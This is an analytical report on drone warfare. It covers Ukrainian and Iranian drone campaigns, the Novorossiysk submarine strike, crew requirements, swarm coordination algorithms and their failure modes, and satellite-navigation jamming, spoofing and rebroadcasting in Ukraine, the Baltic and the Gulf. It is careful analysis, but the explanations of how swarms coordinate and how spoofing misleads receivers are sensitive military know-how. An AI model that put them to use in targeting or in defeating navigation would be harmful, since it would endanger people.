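Most published estimates attribute 70 to 80 percent of casualties (soldiers killed or wounded) in the war in Ukraine to drones. These estimates come mainly from Ukrainians or from governments that support Ukraine. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, applies that range to both armies. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, gave the same range for Russian casualties in The Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?* Molloy puts the share at about 80 percent and adds that small drones account for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. The Week reports "up to 90%" without saying who made the estimate.

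Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in May that drones alone had killed or wounded 156,735 Russian soldiers between December 2025 and April 2026, or about 31,000 a month, and that the figure had been verified in Delta, the command system. The defence minister, Fedorov, counted 35,203 Russians killed or seriously wounded by all weapons in April. Together the figures would put the drones' share at nearly 90 percent, though they cover different periods and perhaps different degrees of injury. The Latvian bureau estimated Russia's killed and seriously wounded from every cause at just over 25,000 a month in 2025, fewer than Brovdi attributes to drones alone. Russian losses may have grown since then, or Brovdi's total may include lighter wounds and people counted twice.

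Hospital records would avoid some of these problems. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, relayed one such figure from Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, who said FPV attacks along roads caused 70 percent of injuries to soldiers and civilians at an unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk. The figure covers a single facility and leaves out everyone who died before reaching it.

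Counting from video probably overstates the drones' share, because a drone films its own hit and an artillery shell does not. The share also depends on what other munitions an army has. Molloy notes that FPV drones became central partly because Ukraine ran short of artillery ammunition. So even if the 80 percent figure is right, it doesn't mean that drones are four times as deadly as everything else an army could have bought.

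These casualties took a very large number of drones. Ukraine used about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy. Euromaidan Press reports that in June 2026 Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones, Ukraine launched about 50% more, and Russia suffered about 39,300 casualties. Even if FPV drones caused nine in ten of those casualties, Ukraine launched roughly 13 drones for each casualty they caused. Many of the drones attacked vehicles and equipment, so those that caused no casualties did not necessarily miss, but Jajcay's experience suggests that a good number did.

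Their effect on movement is easier to establish. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically attack Russian forces. Watling, a land warfare researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, bases this on visits to Ukrainian units. He also thinks Ukraine relied too heavily on drones. They made up for a shortage of soldiers, but small groups of Russian infantry slipped through the thinly held line, and Russia could plan more easily against an army with fewer kinds of weapons.

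Civilians live in and near this belt. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, according to United Nations figures reported in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks*. That was about 30 percent of the civilian casualties the UN recorded in Ukraine in those months.

Russia also uses long-range drones to attack targets far from the front, and Ukraine's air defences try to stop them. By the Latvian bureau's count, Russia launched an average of 85 Shaheds a day in January 2025 and 170 to 190 a day that November. On 13 and 14 May 2026, it sent 1,567 attack drones. The Ukrainian air force reported shooting down or suppressing 1,473 of them, or 94 percent, which left 94 unaccounted for. Ukraine's best defence against the Shahed has been small interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs around $2,300, a fraction of the Shahed's price.

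### The 2026 Iran war

Iran and its allies used the same kind of drone against richer defenders in the war that began on 28 February 2026. They launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the ceasefire in early April, and defenders intercepted about 90 percent of them, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. At that rate, roughly 440 would have got through. Over nearly the same period, Russia launched more than 10,000 at Ukraine and lost a similar proportion.

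The Washington Institute argues that Iran's smaller campaign did more strategic damage because oil plants, ports and airports in the Gulf lie only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch sites. The drones and missiles together cut Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports by 17 percent and stopped commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Drones made up about 71 percent of the strikes that CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* recorded in the first week, and missiles made up the rest.

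Shooting down the drones was expensive, because a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times the price of a Shahed. The crowded sky also confused the defenders, and CSIS reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. An Iranian strike on a base in Kuwait killed six US service members, according to The Week.

The US military lost at least 45 Reaper drones in the war, about a quarter of its fleet, according to Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August. Reapers fly slowly and often low, which makes them fairly easy to hit. One official said that some had crashed because the link to their operators failed. Yet Kenneth Wilsbach, the chief of the US Air Force, said that "no other platform is even close" in the number of strikes on Iran (The EurAsian Times, 2026). Commanders sent Reapers where they would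 have hesitated to send a pilot, and lost aircraft that the factory cannot quickly replace.

### The submarine at Novorossiysk

On the night of 14 December 2025, an explosion occurred beside a Russian Kilo-class submarine at its pier in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk. The Security Service of Ukraine claimed in *SSU hits russian submarine in Novorossiysk (video)* that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had disabled the submarine, and that this was the first such attack. Reuters reported that Moscow denied any damage.

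Satellite photographs supported part of the Russian account. They show a broken corner of the pier a few feet from the submarine, according to The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub*, though the article does not treat them as conclusive. An underwater explosion can damage a hull even if the weapon does not hit it. Russia published a video of the submarine afloat, but it did not show the stern, the part nearest the explosion.

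British military intelligence judged that the strike had "likely" caused significant damage and left the submarine unable to sail, according to Pavliuk (2025), in *UK intelligence analyses Ukrainian strike on Russian submarine in Novorossiysk*. Other Russian vessels had left the port as a precaution by 18 December. The submarine was still in the same position on 19 January, according to Radio Free Europe's comparison of satellite images, described in The Insider's *Russian submarine attacked by Ukrainian drones in Novorossiysk*. The Russian navy would presumably have moved it too if it could, so damage is the more likely explanation, though its extent is unknown and outside analysts have not confirmed which submarine it was.

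The attack reveals little about what underwater drones can do by themselves. The War Zone's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* notes that much about the Sub Sea Baby is still unknown. Ukraine has not explained how the vehicle got into the harbour or whether anyone was steering it. The target was also a stationary submarine at a known pier, which is far easier for a slow vehicle to hit than one at sea.

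### The people behind each vehicle

Uncrewed vehicles still need many people. A small drone on a strike needs three to six people to arm, fly and command it, and others to build it, bring it to the front, charge its batteries and repair it.

Russia has struggled to find enough drone pilots. In four months, it recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted for its drone forces, Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told The Kyiv Independent. Russia also hunts Ukrainian drone pilots to push them back from the front and shorten their drones' reach, according to Watling. In late March 2026, the US military claimed that its campaign with Israel had destroyed or damaged about half of Iran's drone stockpiles, launch equipment and trained crews, and that launches had fallen by more than 90 percent. But Iran and its allies were still launching 20 to 50 drones a day in early April, which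 suggests that a Shahed needs far fewer people at the launch site than an aircraft needs at an airfield.

At the other extreme, the US Air Force estimated in the early 2010s that keeping a Reaper in the air around the clock took about 180 people, including the two who fly it, relief crews, mechanics and the analysts who watch its video. Underwater vehicles need people at the start and end of a mission. Two people can launch a glider from a small boat, while an Orca needs a pier, fuel, and port workers to load its cargo. If something breaks at sea, nobody is there to repair it, and a ship may have to search for a vehicle that can barely communicate.

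Drones can launch with no one present. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones that took off from trucks attacked four Russian military bases, the most distant several thousand kilometres from the front, according to Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau. In July 2026, a Ukrainian sea drone delivered a ground drone that fired on Russian positions, The Week reports. In both operations, people had armed and loaded the machines beforehand.

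An AI system in command would still depend on these people, because once a drone has landed or exploded, someone has to prepare it or a replacement. It would need them least for vehicles already under way. An FPV drone is easy to direct by radio but has less than half an hour of flight left. An extra-large uncrewed submarine could operate for months without a mechanic but could rarely receive new orders.

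## What makes a group of drones a swarm

Armies want one person to direct many drones, instead of needing several people for each. Manufacturers and journalists call almost any attempt at this a "swarm". Here the word means a group of vehicles that adjust to one another's behaviour and share a task without a separate pilot for each. One useful test is whether the loss of one drone would make at least one other change its course, target or timing.

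### Salvos, light shows and many pilots

When Russia launches several hundred Shahed drones in a night, each flies to its preset coordinates, and if the defenders shoot one down, the others carry on as before. This is a salvo, coordinated entirely on the ground. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites evidence that Russia's salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than its smaller ones because Russia lacks good planning software.

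A drone light show looks more cooperative than a salvo but works the same way. Designers draw a storyboard and animate it, and software turns the animation into a timed flight path for each drone, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology, a trade magazine. A ground station sends the paths to the drones by radio. If a drone fails, it leaves a dark spot in the picture because the others keep to their own paths. RUSI notes that such shows have contributed to predictions of Chinese drone swarms over Taiwan.

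When each drone has its own pilot, another crew can take over the target if one drone is lost, but people make that adjustment and every extra drone needs an extra pilot. A source in Russia's arms industry told the state news agency TASS that one operator can switch between several FPV drones while the others stay in cruise control, the Institute for the Study of War reported. This needs fewer pilots, but the drones still do not respond to one another.

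From the ground, a swarm is hard to tell apart from other large groups of drones. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, suggests that swarms may have played a role, but drones flown by hundreds of pilots or launched in a well-timed salvo could have looked the same.

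RUSI prefers the plainer name "single operator, multi-platform" for most of today's systems. One 2007 study predicted that a person could reliably control no more than five vehicles. In 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 from one ground station, and RUSI says 100 is now possible. These figures count how many drones one person can oversee, whether or not the drones coordinate with one another. Two drones that divide up a task without a pilot are already a small swarm.

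### Avoiding duplicate targets

Suppose five drones reach five parked vehicles and each picks one at random. Even if no drone misses, they will hit only 3.4 vehicles on average, because some will pick the same one.

A rule fixed before launch can prevent this without any communication in flight. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can be fired in a salvo in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. The Straits Times counts this as the simplest level of swarming. The salvo falls just short of the definition used here, because each missile attacks according to its own place in the order, whatever happens to the others.

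Russia's V2U drones, which can select their own targets, also react to one another. The colours of their wings set an order. A red drone might attack the most important target while an orange one watches, and if the red drone misses, the orange one takes over its target. This reaction makes the group a swarm, although the drones need only a camera and a clear view of one another. Smoke, trees or a sharp turn can block that view. According to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up in the order before its turn and take the drones following it along.

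Drones with a radio link can divide targets among themselves as they fly. In a common textbook method, each drone broadcasts its distance from each target, and each target goes to the nearest drone. Auterion, an American company, sells swarming software called Nemyx. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Each drone runs its own copy of the software, according to iHLS, so the group does not depend on one machine. But the copies need to hold the same information, and if messages stop getting through, two drones may attack the same target, or each may leave it to the other.

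### Following a leader

A follower keeps a set distance and direction from another vehicle, the leader. It needs only a one-way signal that gives the leader's position, or a camera that keeps the leader in view, so adding followers hardly increases radio traffic and the leader does not need a count of them.

Errors build up if the drones form a chain in which each follows the one in front. If each drone misjudges its position relative to the one in front by about a metre, the tenth follower will typically be about three metres out of place when the errors are random, and ten metres out when they are all in the same direction. The errors don't build up if every drone follows the leader directly, but then every drone must be able to detect the leader or receive its signals.

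The bigger weakness is the loss of the leader. Designers can name a successor in advance, but a follower that loses the leader's signal cannot easily determine whether the leader has crashed or only the link has failed. If the successor takes over while the leader is still flying, the group has two leaders. A drone that loses contact can instead follow a stored plan or fly home.

A ground computer can also do the leader's job by sending instructions to every drone. RUSI describes experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 in which a computer on the ground fed data to a few drones because they could not carry enough computing power themselves. Uncrewed Systems notes that this design has a single point of failure. Drones that decide together avoid that weakness, but their network may need to carry more data. Some designs combine the two, so that all the drones share what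 they detect but one central program chooses the targets.

### Agreement without a leader

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, showed that a simulated flock can look convincing without a leader. He wanted to animate birds without plotting a path for each one, so he gave every bird three rules, now called separation, alignment and cohesion. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and direction of those nearby, and steers towards the middle of the local group. The birds react only to their neighbours, but the whole flock turns together, parts around an obstacle and closes up again.

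The three rules make a flock move but don't give it a destination or a task, so a drone swarm needs further rules about where to go, what to look for and when to stop.

Alignment works by repeated averaging. Suppose four drones, A, B, C and D, form a ring and start on different headings. Each receives headings only from the drones on either side of it, so A receives nothing from C, and B receives nothing from D. In every round, each drone replaces its heading with the average of its own and its two neighbours' headings. In the first round, A averages 82, 91 and 127 degrees, so its new heading is 100 degrees.

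| Round | A | B | C | D | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 82 | 91 | 100 | 127 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 91 | 106 | 103 | 15 |
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 103 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 99 | 100.7 | 100.3 | 1.7 |

The widest gap shrinks to a third in each round, and all four drones settle on 100, the average of the headings they started with. No drone ever had the full set of numbers. The same method works for other values, such as an estimate of where a vehicle is or how much of an area the group has searched. (Headings near north need a different sort of average, since the plain average of 359 and 1 is 180, which is due south.)

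The method slows down as the ring grows. A ring of four drones needs two or three rounds to cut a disagreement to a tenth of its size. A ring of 25 can need about 110 rounds, and a ring of 100 about 1,750. Extra links speed it up but fill the radio channel. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, 25 drones make 300 pairs and 100 drones make 4,950.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes swarm software, has already run into this limit. At one stage, its drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). Some Ukrainian analysts cited in The Straits Times think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that link them are hard to scale up.

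Losing one link in this ring does little harm, because information can travel round the other way. Losing two can split the group. If the links between B and C and between D and A both fail, A and B settle on a heading of 86.5 degrees while C and D settle on 113.5. After flying a kilometre, the two pairs are more than 450 metres further apart, which may put them permanently out of radio range of each other.

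### Swarms in combat

The table compares the main systems and trials by group size and by the work left to people. Most of the information comes from companies with a commercial interest in these systems.

| System | Setting | Group size | What people do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone | In service | A salvo, size varies | Fire the salvo | Press account |
| V2U | Combat | Not published | Set the mission before launch | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage, press accounts |
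| Israeli drones, Gaza | Combat, 2021 | Not published | Not published in detail | Israeli officer |
| Pasika | Combat | Several | Identify targets and order strikes | Company, one Ukrainian operator |
| Swarmer | Combat and tests | Usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | Set the search area and order the attack | Company, one Ukrainian officer |
| Nemyx | Test | 3 | Select the targets | Company, press accounts |
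| Hivemind | Tests, 2025–2026 | 2 aircraft; later a V-BAT with several Hornets | Choose the target and decide to engage | Company |
| British trial | Test, 2026 | 8 | Authorise the strike; one safety pilot per drone | Journalists, company |

Many writers date the first combat swarm to Israel's fighting with Hamas in May 2021. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) called it a "true drone swarm". According to an extract from RealClearDefense on the website of NAE, a French aerospace network, it was a swarm because the drones communicated and made decisions collectively. But the same extract says little is known about the event, and The Straits Times says it is unclear how the drones communicated, which the claim of a true swarm depends on.

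The best account comes from an interview with Major M., an Israeli company commander, relayed in TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*. His unit flew more than 30 sorties in which the drones watched for rocket launches and other weapons attacked. If those sorties were typical, the drones mostly searched for targets, which is easier to coordinate than an attack and less dangerous when the coordination fails.

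Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, is closer to single-operator control. FPV drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that this had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that moved too fast for individual drones to stop. The drones act as a swarm on the way to the battle, but much less so during the attack, because the operator divides the targets among them.

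Swarmer's software does more, letting drones divide an attack among themselves. In the operation that the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, and that Cherevko relays, three drones attacked a Russian position at night. The operator marked an area to search and ordered an attack once the drones had found a target. One drone scouted and plotted a route. The other two, large quadcopters that can each drop up to 25 small bombs, worked out between them which would strike and when. They can change the order if a battery runs low. An officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown up to eight. Tests had reached 25 drones, and the company was preparing one with 100.

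The software cut the crew for such a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. That is still one person per drone in the usual group of three, not counting whoever arms and launches them. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that "in practice, the numbers are lower so far". He attributed this to the work of preparing the drones, not to the software.

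Sources disagree about how widely Ukraine uses such swarms. Kryzhanivska (2025) noted in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that some specialist outlets describe Swarmer's system as in regular use and others as in testing. RUSI says that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, while Swarmer claims more than 82,000 combat missions. Both could be right, because Swarmer's figure does not separate missions with several cooperating drones from those with one, and RUSI applies a demanding standard, that a swarm must respond intelligently to new situations. Even several hundred missions with three drones would be a tiny part of Ukraine's drone use.

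### Tests and demonstrations

The American company Shield AI tested its Hivemind software on aircraft that are larger and faster than quadcopters. In December 2025, the software flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A jets together off California, according to a February company release (Shield AI, 2026). It then flew a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, with several Hornets, which are made by the European company Destinus and unrelated to the $5,000 drone of the same name.

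The crew loaded a plan before launch and sent changes during the flight, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. The V-BAT relayed radio messages between the ground station and the Hornets, so they could receive new orders beyond the range of a direct link. Hivemind timed the Hornets to arrive from several directions at once and rerouted one towards a new target location without anyone redrawing its path. An operator had defined the targets and kept the decision to engage, according to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*.

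In a later test in Spain, an operator picked the target and gave the command that began the final dive onto it, according to Shield AI (2026). All this is the company's own account, which doesn't give the number of Hornets or report any failures. Shield AI says Hivemind already flies one-way attack drones in Ukraine without satellite navigation or communications, but it presents coordinated strikes there as a next step.

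At the British trial near Usk in Wales on 28 April 2026, journalists watched eight quadcopters take off by themselves. Two scouted ahead and the other six tracked targets standing in for an armoured column, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relays a report in The Telegraph. A human operator then authorised a simulated bombing. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that each drone also had a human pilot. Applied Intuition UK, which led the work, said this was a safety requirement for the day that it would not repeat in real operations. The precaution was reasonable with journalists nearby, but it means the trial did not show that one person could safely manage eight drones.

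In a 2022 British army trial, one person flew six drones, and the lead engineer, Dominic Ferrett, told DroneDJ (2022) that he wanted one operator to control 40 or more. In June 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms to search Salisbury Plain. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says the drones autonomously picked out targets in woodland, though one of the soldiers called the software "pretty simple" and described it as dividing up a search area.

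A Russian company, Unmanned Systems, claimed a similar result with three linked drones in March 2026, according to www1.ru (2026). The drones found and recognised an armoured vehicle on a training ground, and an operator confirmed the mock strike. One drone waited to check the result before making its own attack. In all of these strike tests, a person gave the final order, so the tests show more about how well drones can search and time an approach together than about what they would do if left to choose.

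### How one error spreads

The links that let drones share good information also carry bad information. Suppose that D's software freezes in the earlier ring of four drones, so that it keeps broadcasting a heading of 127 degrees. The others keep averaging. After ten rounds, A, B and C are all within five degrees of 127, and they go on turning until they match it. The averaging works as designed, but a single faulty drone has steered the whole group because the heading it broadcast never changed.

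One remedy is for each drone to take the middle of its three values instead of the average. A and B then settle on 91 and C on 100, and none of them adopts D's 127. This protects the three healthy drones from a bad neighbour but weakens their ability to reach agreement, so they no longer agree completely.

A group of three drones may be too small to catch an error by one of them. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that, when a faulty member may send different messages to different neighbours, a group can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of its members work properly. Three drones cannot tolerate one such fault, but four can. Signatures that a faulty drone cannot forge remove this limit as long as the messages arrive, but they prove only who sent a message, not that it is true.

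When drones share reports, one drone's mistake can look like confirmation from several. Suppose that a drone's camera system misidentifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle in one case out of five. If three drones use their own cameras and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred. If one drone looks and the other two pass on its report, a fourth drone also receives three reports, but all three are wrong in one case out of five. Software can avoid counting the same observation three times by labelling each report with the camera it came from, but the labels add data to a network that may already be full.

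Three drones that each examine a target independently may still make the same mistake, because they usually run the same recognition software. If one of them misidentifies a tractor under a tarpaulin from a certain angle, the others probably will too. Different sensors would help more than more drones of the same kind, since a heat camera and an ordinary camera are less likely to fail on the same object.

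The usual Swarmer group has one scout and two bombers, so if the scout misidentifies the target, both bombers act on the mistake unless the operator notices. The operator can refuse to give the order, but has little time to intervene once the attack is under way. With a working link, the operator of a small group could still call off the whole attack, so Ukraine's Arms Monitor overstates the problem when it says that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong but cannot intervene with a swarm. The claim is closer to the truth for correcting one drone among dozens.

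An error in the order reaches every drone at once. If the commander, whether a person or a language model, marks the wrong building, the drones can coordinate their route, timing and targets perfectly and still attack the wrong place. Checking their orders against each other would not reveal the error, because they would all have received the same wrong order.

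## How the vehicles find their position, and what happens without satellites

A drone can fly to a place, hover over it or return home only if its onboard equipment can determine its position. Most aircraft use a satellite receiver, which calculates position and time from the radio signals of satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. Armies now interfere with these signals every day, often to stop drones, and drone makers have responded with other ways to navigate. How well these methods work depends on where a vehicle goes and how long it stays out.

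### Four signals and four unknowns

Every navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so the signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to arrive.

The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around it. A second distance narrows this to a circle, and a third to two points, one of which is usually far out in space. Three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, but it has only a cheap quartz crystal. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a clock error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by about 300 metres. An ordinary crystal can gain or lose a microsecond in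 a second.

The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as another unknown. The distance it measures to satellite *i* is

*dᵢ* = √((*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)² + (*z* − *zᵢ*)²) + *cb*,

where *x*, *y* and *z* give the receiver's position, *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* and *zᵢ* the satellite's, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is how far the receiver's clock runs ahead. Four satellites give four such equations, just enough to find *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*.

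The same method works on a straight road, where the only two unknowns are the car's position and its clock error. Suppose a 60-kilometre road has a transmitter at each end, and a car is 20 kilometres from the left one. If the car's clock is ten microseconds fast, both distances come out 3 kilometres too long, at 23 and 43 kilometres, and add up to 66 kilometres instead of 60. The clock error adds the same amount to both distances, so the receiver takes half of the extra 6 kilometres off each, which gives the right position and the right time.

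In good conditions, the result is accurate to a few metres in position and about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in time, according to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), a page that Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, keeps up to date. Modern receivers usually pick up many more than four satellites and use the extra signals to improve the result and to detect any signal that does not fit the rest.

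### What a drone needs the position for

A drone on a stored route compares its position with the next point, or waypoint, and steers towards it. It also needs to know its position to hover. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can keep a quadcopter level and a barometer can hold its height, but none of them detects a steady sideways drift. In a breeze of 5 metres a second, a level quadcopter can drift nearly 300 metres in a minute. The drone also relies on its position to return to the coordinates it stored at take-off and to stay inside a virtual fence, which is a boundary on a map. An error in its position shifts both the return point and the fence by the same amount.

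Swarms also use satellites to keep time. An ordinary crystal clock would take more than 11 days to drift by a second, so drones that set their clocks before launch can arrive together without satellites. Their radio network needs more precise timing, because drones that share a channel often take turns in slots a few thousandths of a second long, and a crystal clock can drift by a thousandth of a second in 17 minutes. The drones can correct this drift by synchronising with one another. Errors in shared positions are harder to correct. If a drone's estimate of its own position is 200 metres off, the target coordinates it sends to the others are usually 200 metres off too.

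Some drones hardly need satellites. Jajcay's FPV drones had no satellite receiver, and neither do most drones on a fibre-optic cable. Terminal guidance follows an image of the target, so it doesn't need coordinates either, but the drone still needs some way to get close enough to see the target.

### Jamming, spoofing and rebroadcasting

Satellite signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares their strength to the light of a 20-watt bulb spread across the entire Earth. An attacker can block the signals, forge them or rebroadcast real ones, and each method affects a drone differently.

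Jamming leaves the receiver without a position. Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, describes jamming as "shouting over the real signal" in ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. The autopilot can usually detect the loss. A civil drone then starts its fallback procedures, while a military drone may continue with another, less accurate way of navigating.

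Spoofing gives the receiver a false position. Suppose false signals place a drone 2 kilometres north of its true position. The autopilot flies south to correct the error, and the drone ends up 2 kilometres south of its waypoint while its software reports that it has arrived. Everything on board works as designed, so the usual fallbacks may never start. Spoofing may be one reason drones from the war in Ukraine sometimes stray into the airspace of Russia's neighbours. Whoever controls the false position can sometimes also take the drone from its operator.

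In rebroadcasting, which engineers call meaconing, someone picks up real satellite signals at one place and sends them out again more strongly. The signals all pass through the same antenna, so they arrive with the same extra delay, which the receiver treats as a clock error. It therefore calculates the position of the antenna that picked the signals up, and a time that is slightly late. Every vehicle that receives the rebroadcast calculates the same position, even if the vehicles are kilometres apart. Checking whether the messages are genuine does not help much, because rebroadcasting does not alter them.

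It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone forged satellite signals or rebroadcast real ones. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, ships' navigation systems placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Either method could do this. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that on 10 March ships appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. That looks more like forgery, since a single fixed antenna rebroadcasting real signals would place every ship at one point.

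### Ukraine

Interference is most intense in Ukraine, but the statistics on it are poorest there, because most public figures elsewhere come from airliners and merchant ships, and no airliners have flown over Ukraine since February 2022. Jacobs reports that Sean Gorman, an American technologist, and his team at the company Zephr attached smartphones to drones there and used the phones' records of signal strength to locate jammers.

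Drone losses give only a rough indication of the effect of jamming satellite signals. The jamming that brought down many of Jajcay's drones blocked the radio link to the pilot, not satellite signals. The Ukrainian air force counts the Russian drones it has "suppressed" together with those it has shot down, so we can't tell from its totals how many lost their way. Russia also jams satellite signals on its own territory. Müürsepp says it has reportedly installed a large network of small jammers, some on mobile phone towers, to protect strategic sites from Ukrainian drones.

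### The Baltic

Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that Russian interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025 (TRT World, *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*). In April, it affected 27.4 percent of flights in the region. The governments traced it to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, 2025). "Affected" covers disruptions of varying severity, and most of these flights will have landed normally, since airliners carry other navigation systems and airports have ground-based landing aids.

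National counts show how quickly the problem grew after 2023, though each country counts differently.

| Place and what it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, reports from flights | 236 | 2,800 | 1,704 | 940 by the end of April |
| Sweden, incidents in its airspace | 55 | 495 | 733 by August | 38 early in the year |
| Latvia, cases in its airspace | Not given | Not given | About 400 by the end of April | 379 by the end of April |
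| Bornholm, cases at one Danish station | Not given | 11 | 16 | 30 by about August |

The Finnish figures come from Traficom. The Swedish figures come from the country's transport agency, as reported in AFP's *Sharp rise in GPS jamming in aviation over Baltic Sea* (2025), The Insider's *Sweden reports sharp rise in GPS disruptions over the Baltic* and Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS* ("How Russian electronic warfare is forcing ships to give up GPS"). The Dnes.bg article is a Bulgarian summary of an investigation by The Times. BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) gives the Latvian count, and Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) ("Record number of GPS disruptions in the Baltic") gives the Danish count.

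The apparent fall in Finland after 2024 is misleading, because interference had become so common by May 2024 that the agency stopped asking airlines to report every incident. It received 940 reports in the first four months of 2026, compared with an average of 568 per four months in 2025. The low Swedish figure for 2026 covers only the start of the year, and interference varies with the season. Erko Kullu, who manages radio frequencies for an Estonian regulator, says the effects are much worse in warm, sunny weather, when radio waves from Russia travel more easily over the Gulf of Finland. Sweden's worst month was June 2025, with 248 incidents. Interference has stayed high in 2026 without a clear common trend, rising in Finland and on Bornholm and falling slightly in Latvia.

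Ships have fewer alternatives to satellite navigation than aircraft do. Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the Polish company GPSPatron recorded interference from Kaliningrad in Gdańsk Bay that lasted up to 20 hours at a time, according to Dnes.bg. Several German warships briefly lost satellite navigation there during an exercise in April 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku* ("Kaliningrad jams GPS in the eastern Baltic"). Jens Nielsen, who owns and captains a cargo ship, told Danish radio that he had no proper signal for a whole day in July 2026 between Gdańsk and Gotland. His autopilot stopped working, so someone had to steer by hand with a magnetic compass, and an uncrewed boat with the same equipment would have had no one aboard to do that.

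Two larger waves followed in November 2026, according to Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*. A Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, then landed on time from another direction. Between 21 and 23 November, the interference reached Stockholm, Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki, according to BlackSeaNews' *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями GPS* ("Estonia, Sweden and Finland faced GPS failures"). A Danish naval officer blamed mostly Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst attributed it to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. They could both be right if the ship was working for Russia, but neither account establishes that.

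### The Gulf

Interference with satellite navigation was already a routine problem in the Gulf and the Red Sea before the Iran war. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, and many observers blamed interference. In June, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval office that advises merchant ships, described persistently high interference in the region. In October, Qatar unusually ordered vessels to stop sailing because of what it called a "technical fault in GPS", then allowed daytime sailing two days later, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025). Nobody identified the source of the interference. JMIC (2025) reported that month that it affected equipment using GPS, Galileo and GLONASS.

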